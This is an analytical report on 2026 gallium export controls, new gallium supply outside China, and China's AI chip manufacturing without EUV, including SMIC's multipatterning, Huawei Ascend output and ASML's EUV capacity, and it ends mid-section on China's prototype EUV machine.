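The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and the date for the October notices comes from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China announced the gallium renewal on 24 November, three days before the old suspension ran out, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The gallium suspension now ends 17 days after the wider truce, the same gap as between the first suspensions,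 so China seems simply to have added two months to each.

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, called the renewal "an extension of the suspension of US-specific restrictions", which leaves the rest of China's control system in place. She also noted that the suspension's new end date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026, a Voice of America report republished by Alaska Native News).

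The main advantage of a short renewal for Beijing is that it can restore the restriction by letting the suspension lapse, without breaking a promise, which is useful while American policy is still changing. On 16 November the United States issued new controls on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power in some foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. China still renewed the gallium suspension eight days later, whereas in December 2024 it had responded to new American chip controls within a day. The day after the renewal, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China had already warned it might adjust its own tariffs in response to such a move. China can also decide by late January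 whether to let the gallium suspension lapse.

The short renewal also limits what American buyers can gain. It lasts only about 42 working days, while regulations in force since December 2024 give Chinese officials 45 working days to decide on a licence application, plus any time they need for expert review or verification. An exporter that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the presumption of denial returned. China seems to have granted few licences even during the first suspension, which lasted a year, so it gives up very little by adding two months.

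Chinese commentators present the renewal as a concession. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called it "continued goodwill and flexibility". Zhou argued that China's controls protect its security and international stability, and that clear signals help companies anticipate changes in supply. For *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), Ma interviewed other Chinese experts about the earlier renewals. They saw these renewals as proof that both sides were keeping their commitments, and urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

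They have a point about the two sides, because the short renewal was not just a Chinese tactic. The United States also renewed its suspensions for only two months, which Bessent defended as "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". Zhou's argument about predictability is harder to accept for gallium, because buyers had three days' notice of a suspension that may end before they can use it. If companies conclude that Chinese gallium will never be dependable, they will have more reason to pay for other sources, even expensive ones, and China's leverage will shrink.

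## New gallium supply outside China, 2023 to 2026

China's restrictions have prompted many plans for new gallium plants elsewhere, but almost no new production. According to Schnebele, Japan and Russia were the only countries outside China to produce primary gallium in 2025, and together they made about 9 tonnes, no more than in 2024. Plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine had the capacity to make perhaps 100 tonnes a year but made none, even though the price outside China was rising steeply. By 2028 new plants could supply more gallium than the world outside China used in 2022, but their owners would then have to stay in business when cheap Chinese gallium returned to the market.

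### The projects

Most of the new plants will recover gallium at existing alumina refineries, so they don't require new mines. The table lists the main projects that have both funding and a site.

| Owner | Place | Source of gallium | Planned tonnes a year | Public money | Promised start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Sojitz and three governments | Wagerup, Western Australia | Alumina refining | 100 | About US$174m (US), nearly A$70m (Australia), and a Japanese share | Originally 2026 | Construction began in August |
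| ATALCO | Gramercy, Louisiana | Alumina refining | Up to 50 | US$400m, for the whole refinery | Autumn 2026 (pilot) | Pilot built, in testing in September |
| Metlen | Agios Nikolaos, Greece | Alumina refining | 50 | €90m, for a wider expansion | Third quarter of 2027 | Under construction |
| Rio Tinto, with Indium Corporation | Saguenay, Quebec | Alumina refining | Up to 4 | Up to C$18.95m | 2027 (pilot) | Pilot announced in March |
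| ElementUSA | Louisiana | Refinery waste | Not published | US$29.9m | Not published | In development |

The Wagerup plant would supply about a tenth of world demand, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026). Alcoa, an American aluminium company, will build and run it. Its partners are the governments of Australia, Japan and the United States, and the Japanese trading house Sojitz. The American contribution is the largest so far disclosed, and Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery* describes it as an equity investment. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

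The Wagerup gallium project is behind schedule. Golubkova (2025) reported in *Japan's Sojitz, JOGMEC team up with Alcoa for gallium study in Australia* that, in August 2025, Sojitz was aiming for an investment decision by the end of that year and production in 2026. The partners made the decision in July 2026 and broke ground a month later, which rules out production in 2026.

The Gramercy refinery is further along with a smaller plant. Semiconductor Today's *ATALCO reaches $800m in funding for alumina refinery* (2026) reports that the owner, Atlantic Alumina Company (ATALCO), has built a pilot plant and expected its first gallium in the autumn. ATALCO raised $800 million in 2026, half of it from the Department of War, but the money also pays to revive the only operating alumina refinery in the United States. Dividing the full $800 million by 50 tonnes would therefore greatly overstate the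 cost of the gallium.

Gallium produced at Gramercy will still depend on foreign ore. The refinery runs entirely on Jamaican bauxite, according to SMM's *US Gallium Strategy Remains Heavily Dependent on Jamaican Bauxite* (2026). Most American bauxite contains too much silica to make good alumina, so a domestic mine could not easily replace the Jamaican supply. Jamaica is a much less worrying supplier than China for an American buyer, but a long interruption in its bauxite shipments would stop production of both alumina and gallium at Gramercy.

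Metlen, a Greek energy and metals company that mines its own bauxite, plans to start selling gallium in 2027 and to reach full capacity in 2028. Its target of 50 tonnes a year looks demanding. Metlen wants to mine about two million tonnes of bauxite a year, which would contain 100 tonnes of gallium at the world average of 50 grams a tonne. It would have to recover half of that gallium, unless its ore is richer than average or it also refines imported bauxite. Its first batch weighed 5 kilograms, according to the trade site Metalnomist.

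The mining company Rio Tinto extracted its first gallium in May 2025 with Indium Corporation, an American metals refiner. It will test the process in a pilot plant before building a 4-tonne demonstration plant. Canada's federal government has conditionally agreed to contribute money to the pilot that Rio Tinto won't have to repay, according to *Rio Tinto to build pilot gallium plant in Quebec* (Webb, 2026).

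Other projects start from red mud, the waste left after a refinery dissolves the alumina out of bauxite. Some gallium stays in the mud, and companies have already mined and crushed the material, but they have to separate the gallium from large amounts of iron and other metals. ElementUSA is developing a process to do this in Louisiana. The US Department of Energy has chosen Alcoa for a pilot in Saline County, Arkansas, one of nine projects that share $162 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alcoa Chosen for Critical Minerals Project in Saline County* (2026). These are research projects, and it is too early to count on their output.

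Zinc smelters are another possible source, because some American zinc ores contain as much gallium per tonne as average bauxite. The South Korean smelting company Korea Zinc announced in 2025 that it would start recovering gallium at its Onsan smelter, producing about 15 tonnes a year from 2028. In December 2025 it announced a large new smelter at Clarksville, Tennessee, with the US government as a shareholder. Gallium would be one of about a dozen metals made at the plant, but not before 2029.

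### Planned capacity and demand

The four alumina projects with published targets add up to

100 + 50 + 50 + 4 = 204 tonnes a year.

None of the four has begun commercial production, and they have supplied only trial quantities so far. If all four reach their targets, their combined output will exceed the 169 tonnes of primary gallium that the world outside China used in 2022, according to the US Geological Survey's model of a Chinese ban. Korea Zinc's Onsan plant would raise the total to about 219 tonnes.

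Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. The Geological Survey's estimates of Chinese net exports range from 96 to 214 tonnes. Adding the 10 tonnes that other countries produced gives a demand of 106 to 224 tonnes, so the four plants could supply between 91 percent and nearly 200 percent of demand. Growth of 5 percent a year from 2022 would take the central estimate of demand to about 226 tonnes by 2028, but the high price has probably held demand back.

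These targets are uncertain because two of the four are upper limits and a new chemical process often takes years to reach its planned output. At half their planned capacity, the plants would meet 60 percent of 2022 demand. Powers-Riggs and colleagues expect the new projects to reach full operation no earlier than mid-2027.

If it succeeds, Wagerup alone would cut China's share of the rest of the world's primary gallium supply from 94 percent to 35 percent, based on 2022 figures. Chipmakers could not switch immediately, because they have to test a new supplier's metal before using it in products such as satellites and radars.

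### A market that one plant can flood

World production was about 900 tonnes in 2025, and Chinese buyers used most of it. In a market this small, a new plant can ruin the price it needs to survive. Suppose Chinese exports returned to their 2022 level and Wagerup added 100 tonnes. With the response to price in the Geological Survey's model, buyers would take the extra metal only if the price fell to

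(269/169)^(−1/0.53) ≈ 0.42

of its earlier level. From the Chinese price of $240 a kilogram in June 2023, just before the first controls, that would be a fall to about $100. With all 204 tonnes on the market, the price would be about $54. These figures stretch the model well beyond the small changes it suits best, and some producers would cut output before the price fell so far. But the direction is hard to dispute.

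China can add much more gallium than that. Schnebele puts China's capacity at 1,600 tonnes a year, 700 more than it produced in 2025. Those unused 700 tonnes are about four times what the rest of the world used in 2022. Chinese refiners could therefore push down the price without building anything if Beijing approved more export licences.

Investors' returns on new gallium plants depend heavily on the gallium price. Metlen says it can make gallium for under $300 a kilogram and is working towards $100, while the European price had reportedly passed $3,000 by September, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). If Wagerup also produced gallium at $300 a kilogram, its 100 tonnes would earn a profit of $270 million a year at the September price, enough to repay the American investment within a year. At the June 2023 price, it would lose $6 million a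 year.

Large aluminium companies have had little financial reason to produce gallium. At $240 a kilogram, 100 tonnes would bring in $24 million, about 0.2% of Alcoa's yearly revenue. Alcoa still doesn't expect the gallium project to have a material effect on its results, according to Semiconductor Today's *Australia, Japan, the USA and Alcoa investing in gallium project* (2026).

A journalist at the Wagerup groundbreaking asked why a company of Alcoa's size needed taxpayers' money. Australia's resources minister, Madeleine King, replied that Australia would not normally have made gallium while it could buy it freely abroad (King, in *Press conference launching gallium project*). She added that the plant would become more economic "as time goes on and the supply goes up". Costs may well fall as operators gain experience, but if supply rises everywhere, it will put downward pressure on the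 price, and the plant could need more government support later.

### Who carries the price risk

Governments have mostly responded by buying stakes in companies. Mathur (2026) describes this as part of a shift in American minerals policy from grants to equity. The US government began with a $150 million stake in ATALCO in January and took part in a further $350 million of preferred equity in August.

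A state shareholding helps most before a plant opens, when private investors hesitate to fund a project that a change in Chinese policy could make worthless. If the plant makes a profit, taxpayers share it. But owning shares doesn't raise the price of gallium, so if the price collapses after construction, the government must either put in more money or lose what it has already spent.

A purchase guarantee deals with the price directly. Under a non-binding plan from October 2025, the governments and Sojitz would each receive gallium from Wagerup in proportion to their investment, according to *US, Australia to support Alcoa’s gallium plant development in Western Australia*. The plant would then have buyers even when Chinese gallium was cheaper, although much depends on the price the partners agree to pay.

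Metlen has looked for private buyers instead. An American technology company has contracted for about 25 percent of Metlen's future output and a Japanese chemical company for up to 16 percent. Semiconductor Today's *Greece’s METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* calls it almost certain that Metlen will sell all 50 tonnes before production starts, but the two contracts so far cover at most 20.5 tonnes.

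European companies have been slower to sign. Metlen's chairman, Evangelos Mytilineos, told the Financial Times that American and Japanese buyers were more enthusiastic, according to Move the Needle. The European Investment Bank is helping to finance the plant, which Metlen estimates could meet all current European demand, but much of the gallium may go outside Europe.

The reluctance makes sense for an individual company. A chipmaker that signs a ten-year contract could end up paying more than a competitor that buys Chinese metal. All European users would benefit from a supplier that China cannot cut off, but the companies that sign would bear the cost. Some may also be waiting for Metlen to prove the quality of its metal.

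A price floor would spread that cost across taxpayers. The government guarantees a minimum price and pays the difference when the market price falls below it. For gallium this would be cheap. If governments guaranteed the four plants $400 a kilogram and the market price fell to $200, they would owe $200 a kilogram on 204,000 kilograms a year, or about $41 million, roughly a tenth of what the Department of War has put into Gramercy. The main danger is setting the floor too high, because a plant with a guaranteed price has less reason to reduce its costs.

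Governments already use price floors for rare earths. The Defense Department promised one to the American producer MP Materials in 2025, and the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, has urged Australia and Japan to consider more of them. A floor seems better suited to gallium than another round of equity investment, because the metal is cheap to make once a plant is running and the greatest risk is a sudden fall in price.

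### Recycling and stockpiles

Recycling cannot substitute for new plants. Recyclers outside China recovered about 105 tonnes of gallium a year around 2022, so this metal was already part of the supply before the controls began. Nearly all of it comes from factory scrap left over from cutting and polishing wafers. Schnebele records no American recovery from discarded products, which contain tiny amounts of gallium spread over many small chips.

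More efficient factories leave less gallium scrap to recycle, and the metal in most scrap still came from China originally. Scrap from gallium produced at the new plants in Wagerup or Gramercy would not have originated in China, so recycling it would add to the benefit of those plants.

The United States was late to start a stockpile, which can protect factories from a sudden cut-off in supply. American users held about 3.4 tonnes of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for nine weeks. In 2026 the government launched Project Vault, a $12 billion programme to stockpile strategic minerals, financed mostly by a $10 billion loan from the US Export-Import Bank.

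Paying for gallium is the easy part of securing a supply. American factories use about 19 tonnes a year, which would cost $57 million at $3,000 a kilogram, less than half a percent of Project Vault's budget. At the June 2023 price, it would have cost under $5 million.

The difficulty is that the government would be buying metal that factories need now. Powers-Riggs and colleagues warn that large purchases in a tight market could raise prices further and worsen the shortage. Suppose 100 tonnes are available outside China and the government buys 20. Other users then have to manage with 80, and the price must rise until they cut their consumption by a fifth:

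0.8^(−1/0.53) ≈ 1.52.

The purchase raises the price by about half. In 2022, when the world produced 638 tonnes and buyers could order freely from China, taking 20 tonnes off the market would have raised the price by at most about 6 percent.

American import figures may already show some stockpiling. The United States imported about 25 tonnes of gallium metal in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, while its factories used only about 19 tonnes and did not add to their stocks. Traders or the government may hold the rest, but companies could also have re-exported it, and some metal may have crossed the Canadian border more than once.

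Governments could help the new plants by waiting until 2028 to start stockpiling gallium. Buying a few dozen tonnes a year from then would support the price as new supply threatened to lower it, and would fill the stockpile much more cheaply than buying now. However, American factories would stay exposed until then. A sensible compromise might be to buy small amounts now for military uses where gallium has no substitute, and leave larger purchases until the plants are running.

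### Japan's long effort to escape Chinese rare earths

Japan has looked for alternatives to Chinese minerals before. In September 2010, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped. China denied ordering an embargo. At the time, Japan bought about 90 percent of its rare earths from China, and its government quickly set aside around ¥100 billion to find new suppliers, encourage recycling and help manufacturers use less.

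The most important result was a partnership with Lynas, an Australian mining company. In 2011 Sojitz and JOGMEC, the state-owned body that supports Japanese mining investments, financed the company and secured exclusive rights to sell its light rare earths in Japan. Sojitz now accounts for more than 70 percent of Japanese sales of neodymium, a light rare earth used in magnets, according to *Japan’s Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia*.

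Lynas nearly failed after rare earth prices rose sharply in 2011 and then collapsed, as China exported more and users found ways to use less. Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay and lowered its interest, which a commercial bank might well have refused.

Even so, Japan still bought around 60 percent of its rare earths from China in the early 2020s. It depended almost completely on China for heavy rare earths, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. In 2023, Sojitz and JOGMEC arranged for Lynas to supply two of these, dysprosium and terbium. The first shipments reached Japan in late 2025, fifteen years after the embargo.

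Gallium should take less time than rare earths did because Alcoa is adding a unit to a refinery that already handles the ore, while Lynas had to develop a mine and build a complicated separation plant in Malaysia. A much smaller investment could also replace most of the Chinese gallium supply. But Wagerup, Gramercy and Metlen will have to share a market of perhaps 200 tonnes, whereas the rare-earth market was large enough for Lynas to grow alongside Chinese producers. Sojitz and JOGMEC, which also invested in Lynas, are partners at Wagerup, so at least two of its investors know from experience that returns may take a long time.

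## Making AI chips without EUV: what China has achieved by 2026

China has still not received an EUV machine, but in late 2025 Huawei was selling a phone whose processor has slightly more transistors per square millimetre than a TSMC process that does use EUV. SMIC made the processor with immersion DUV machines, printing its finest layers in several stages. This method is slow and wastes many chips. Huawei's AI chips for 2026 should have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. A shortage of memory, rather than of lithography machines, is now the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make.

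### Four wires from one printed line

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report what the research firm SemiAnalysis found when it cut through the processor and examined it with an electron microscope. The finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, measured from the middle of one to the middle of the next. An immersion DUV machine can print lines 38 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, so its lines are at least 76 nanometres apart. SMIC therefore has to make four wires from every line it prints. The usual method works like this:

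1. The lithography machine prints lines 130 nanometres apart, and an etching tool turns them into ridges of a temporary material.
2. Another tool covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. Etching straight down removes the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them, but leaves it on their sides.
4. A further etch removes the ridges. Each leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls are 65 nanometres apart.
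5. The chipmaker repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as ridges, and gets new walls 32.5 nanometres apart.
6. The lithography machine exposes the wafer at least once more to mark where the wires should end, and etching transfers the finished pattern to the chip.

Stopping after step 4 gives double patterning, which can produce lines as close as 38 nanometres apart. In the next two wiring layers of Huawei's processor, the wires are 38 and 40 nanometres apart, at or just above that limit. A standard EUV machine can in principle print lines 26 nanometres apart, so it might need only one exposure and one etch for even the finest layer.

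Each extra step can add an error. The thickness of the film sets the width and spacing of the wires. Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. The exposure in step 6 also has to line up with the walls already on the wafer. The gaps between the finest wires are about 10 nanometres wide, so a 2-nanometre misalignment equals a fifth of a gap's width.

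### What the extra steps cost

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that a Chinese factory needs 1.5 to 2 times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each.

The losses multiply. If each added step keeps 99 percent of the chips, thirty added steps keep

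0.99^30 ≈ 0.74,

or about 74 percent. At 98 percent a step, only 55 percent would survive, and at 99.9 percent, 97 percent would. A chipmaker can therefore gain a great deal from small improvements to each step, which is one reason a process that looks hopeless at first may become usable after a few years.

Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips it produces may work. If the extra cost is per wafer, and assuming for illustration that 80 percent of TSMC's chips work, each working chip from SMIC would cost nearly six times as much. Few commercial customers would pay that much if they could buy from TSMC, which Huawei cannot do.

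Large chips suffer most, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. The research group Epoch AI (2026) gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same density of defects, the share of 800-square-millimetre chips that work would be

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 0.12.

This probably explains why Huawei made its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor used two of about 665. In the same example, 35 percent of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18 percent of the larger ones.

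### From SMIC's first 7 nm chips to N+3

SMIC's first 7 nm process, which it calls N+1, reached the market in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC used its successor, N+2, to make the 2023 Huawei phone processor that alarmed US officials. It then used N+3 to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

| SMIC process | First known Huawei processor | Million transistors per square millimetre | Similar process elsewhere |
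|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Kirin 9000s, 2023 | About 93 | |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 113 | TSMC N6 (108) |
| N+4 | Projected | 138 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 | Projected | 164 | Intel 18A, high-performance version |

The last three densities are from Ahmad and Wagner, and the N+2 figure follows from their measurements of how much the basic circuit cells shrank.

Two independent teardowns indicate that SMIC's N+3 process is a refinement of 7 nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls it a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, and Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports the firm's view that it falls between 7 nm and 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner place it beside TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. They warn against reading much into the spacing of N+3's finest wires, which is tighter than the 36 nanometres in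 Intel's newest processors. Intel has moved the power supply to the back of the chip, so it has less need to pack the wires on the front tightly.

The processor is well behind its competitors. An Apple low-power core does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Low-power cores are usually more efficient than fast ones, so the comparison slightly favors Apple. Some of the difference also comes from Huawei's design. A teardown cannot show what share of SMIC's chips worked.

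SMIC has done better than many people expected, but its progress was not thought impossible. The American rules of October 2022 were meant to keep Chinese logic factories from advancing past 16 or 14 nm, but SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips by then. Before SMIC's N+3 process appeared, Tom's Hardware wrote that anything finer than 7 nm required EUV. Engineers had reason to doubt this, because TSMC introduced a 7 nm process without EUV in 2018, and Intel had pushed DUV to a similar density.

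SMIC's next step, N+4, would probably require quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer and cost more than the previous step. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which bonds one layer of working circuits on top of another. Its first AI chip with this design is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser silicon.

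Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, so restrictions aimed at SMIC alone may matter less in future.

### How many AI chips could the DUV machines make?

Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that China's "several hundred" immersion machines will almost certainly be able to print the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei wants in 2026. They base this on the machines ASML sold in a single year. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales, so they probably received about 90. Most were of a type that can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, one machine could make

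275 × 8,760 ≈ 2.4 million

exposures a year. Allowing for multi-patterning and poor yields, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers.

This is a theoretical ceiling because it assumes that the machines run every hour of the year, without maintenance or waiting, and are all used for advanced chips. Many Chinese buyers make older kinds of chip. The factories also need other tools, and engineers who can make the process work. Fedasiuk and Torres favour tighter controls on DUV, so a high estimate helps their case.

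Even so, their conclusion about the 1.6 million dies holds under much harsher assumptions. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If only 20 percent work, each wafer yields 28 good dies, so Huawei needs about 57,000 wafers. At 100 exposures per wafer, that is 5.7 million exposures, which about five machines could complete in a year at half their theoretical speed.

That large margin also makes the number of machines a poor guide to how many AI chips China will produce. SMIC's factory capacity is a tighter limit, though estimates of it vary widely. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase this capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. Even 20,000 a month would be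 four times what Huawei needs for 1.6 million dies at a 20 percent yield.

Huawei's recent output is a limited guide to what SMIC can produce. Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but most used dies that TSMC had made, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had got around American controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. The stock of TSMC dies is running out, so Huawei's output in 2026 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing.

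Epoch AI reaches a less alarming conclusion than Fedasiuk and Torres by starting from memory instead of lithography. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
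| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Each chip contains two logic dies, so this estimate implies about 3 million dies, more than the target in Fedasiuk and Torres's paper. The disagreement is about how useful those dies are. Only 240,000 of the chips combine them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the most common model uses slower memory. The breakdown is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative.

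Other Chinese companies add to the total but compete for the same supplies. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip designer Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 but, like Huawei, depends on SMIC's capacity and on scarce HBM.

### Chinese and American chips compared

The table uses Epoch AI's figures. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, measured here with the low-precision numbers AI models can use. The last row gives each company's output as the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022.

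| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| AI chips of all types, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100 equivalents, 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful, so the total computing power it produces is about 26 times Huawei's. The gap is smaller for work limited by memory speed, such as generating a chatbot's answer word by word. Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950DT may offer the same value for money there. But Nvidia's software is much better, so the gap in practice is probably wider than in these figures.

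Huawei can make up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, and the company plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. The larger system will not give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so its performance will depend heavily on how well the software assigns related work to chips that are close together.

### EUV, memory and chip sales

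China cannot buy EUV machines, legally buy foreign HBM, or freely buy the best American AI chips. Only the lack of EUV machines explains why SMIC's transistors are so large.

Transistor density accounts for a modest part of the present gap between individual chips. Nvidia makes the B300's generation of chips on a 4 nm process, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That process is a refinement of TSMC's N5, which has about 1.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre as SMIC's N+3. The B300 also has about twice as much logic silicon as the 950DT. Density and silicon area together explain a factor of about 2.4 in the 6.75-fold gap, and the remaining factor of nearly 3 comes from clock speed, power and design.

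The lack of EUV also affects Huawei indirectly, by pushing it towards smaller dies and limiting how fast its chips can run on the same power. The direct effect on density is growing too, since Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a TSMC process with twice the density of N+3.

Memory is the tighter limit on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would therefore have nearly 200 times as much total computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028, as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT expands, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to about 9 times. Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much total computing power, but Huawei's weaker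 chips would contribute nearly as much to the gap as its lack of memory.

China's lack of EUV machines does not explain its HBM shortage, because Micron appears to have shipped leading HBM without any EUV layers. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls cut off legal supplies around the end of 2024, and their own production had only just begun.

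Limits on chip sales affect what China can buy rather than what it can make. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of chips that American rules restrict with those they leave unrestricted. It found a gap of 23.6 times, which recently proposed changes could reduce to 3.54 times. Changing the rules could therefore improve the chips available to Chinese AI companies more than SMIC could through finer printing by 2030.

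The restrictions on sales also help Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, which leaves Chinese companies with little choice but to buy domestic chips, even though SMIC's low yields make them expensive. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, demand for domestic chips would fall, and SMIC would lose some of the revenue it uses to improve its manufacturing.

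### How many EUV machines does AI need?

Chipmakers outside China have EUV, but may not be able to get enough of it. In a 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated how much EUV work it takes to make the Nvidia Rubin chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
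| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | About 14 | 0.1 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | About 5 | 0.8 million |

Patel gave the numbers of wafers, the 20 exposures at 3 nm and the total of about 2 million. The 14 is TSMC's figure for its 5 nm generation. The rest of the total works out to about five exposures for each memory wafer, which fits Samsung's plan to use more than five EUV layers.

Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and works 90 percent of the time, which comes to

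75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

exposures a year. Two million exposures would then keep about 3.4 machines busy for a year, which Patel rounds to three and a half. These cost about $1.2 billion, against roughly $50 billion for the whole gigawatt.

Machine speed is the most doubtful part of the calculation. ASML rates its newest standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, and the Live in the Future blog post *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* uses 230 for every machine in the world. At 220, a gigawatt would need only 1.2 machines. Patel's figure is probably closer to what factories achieve, because many machines are older and chipmakers often expose wafers for longer than ASML assumes in its rating, to get cleaner patterns. But the figure may be too low for new machines, and Patel leaves out future speed improvements.

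On his figures, AI does not yet use most of the world's EUV capacity. A rack of 72 Rubin chips draws about 225 kilowatts, or 3.1 kilowatts a chip. If all 5.9 million of Nvidia's chips for 2026 drew that much, they would use about 18 gigawatts, and making them would take roughly 64 EUV machines. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300. Google, Amazon and other companies also design AI chips, so the total for AI is higher, but phones, computers and ordinary memory still take up much of the capacity.

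Patel expects about 700 machines by the end of 2030, enough for

700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts

of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would take about a quarter of the total. ASML has since raised its plans. It now hopes to make around 110 standard EUV machines in 2028, a level that Patel did not expect before the end of the decade. If it stayed at 110 through 2030, the total would rise only to about 215 gigawatts, because machines sold in earlier years make up so much of the fleet. Doubling the average speed to 150 wafers an hour would do far more.

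In 2026, memory and factory space limit the supply of AI chips more than EUV does. Patel expects ASML to become the main constraint by 2028 or 2029, because chip factories can be built in two or three years, while ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss, are slow to expand. ASML also expects a shortfall, which lends this some support. EUV therefore seems likely to slow the most ambitious expansion plans but still allow output several times today's level.

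By the same arithmetic, three or four of the EUV machines that the export ban keeps from China could print the fine layers for one gigawatt of Nvidia's 2026 chips. At their average performance, those chips would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. To make that many chips, SMIC would also need TSMC's skill in using the machines and much more memory.

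## Attempts to replace ASML, in China and the United States

China has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that produces light but, as far as is publicly known, has not yet made a working chip. Chinese companies have also begun building immersion DUV machines, about five in 2026, partly from foreign components. The US government is investing in a new light source for ASML's machines, while an American startup, Substrate, hopes to compete with ASML using X-rays. ASML will probably remain the only seller of production EUV machines until at least the early 2030s.

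### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters revealed China's prototype EUV machine in December 2025. A team of former ASML engineers had finished it early that year in a high-security laboratory by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus, but the prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. The team made it many times larger to get more power after failing to match ASML's dimensions. Some parts come from older ASML machines or from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and others are export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

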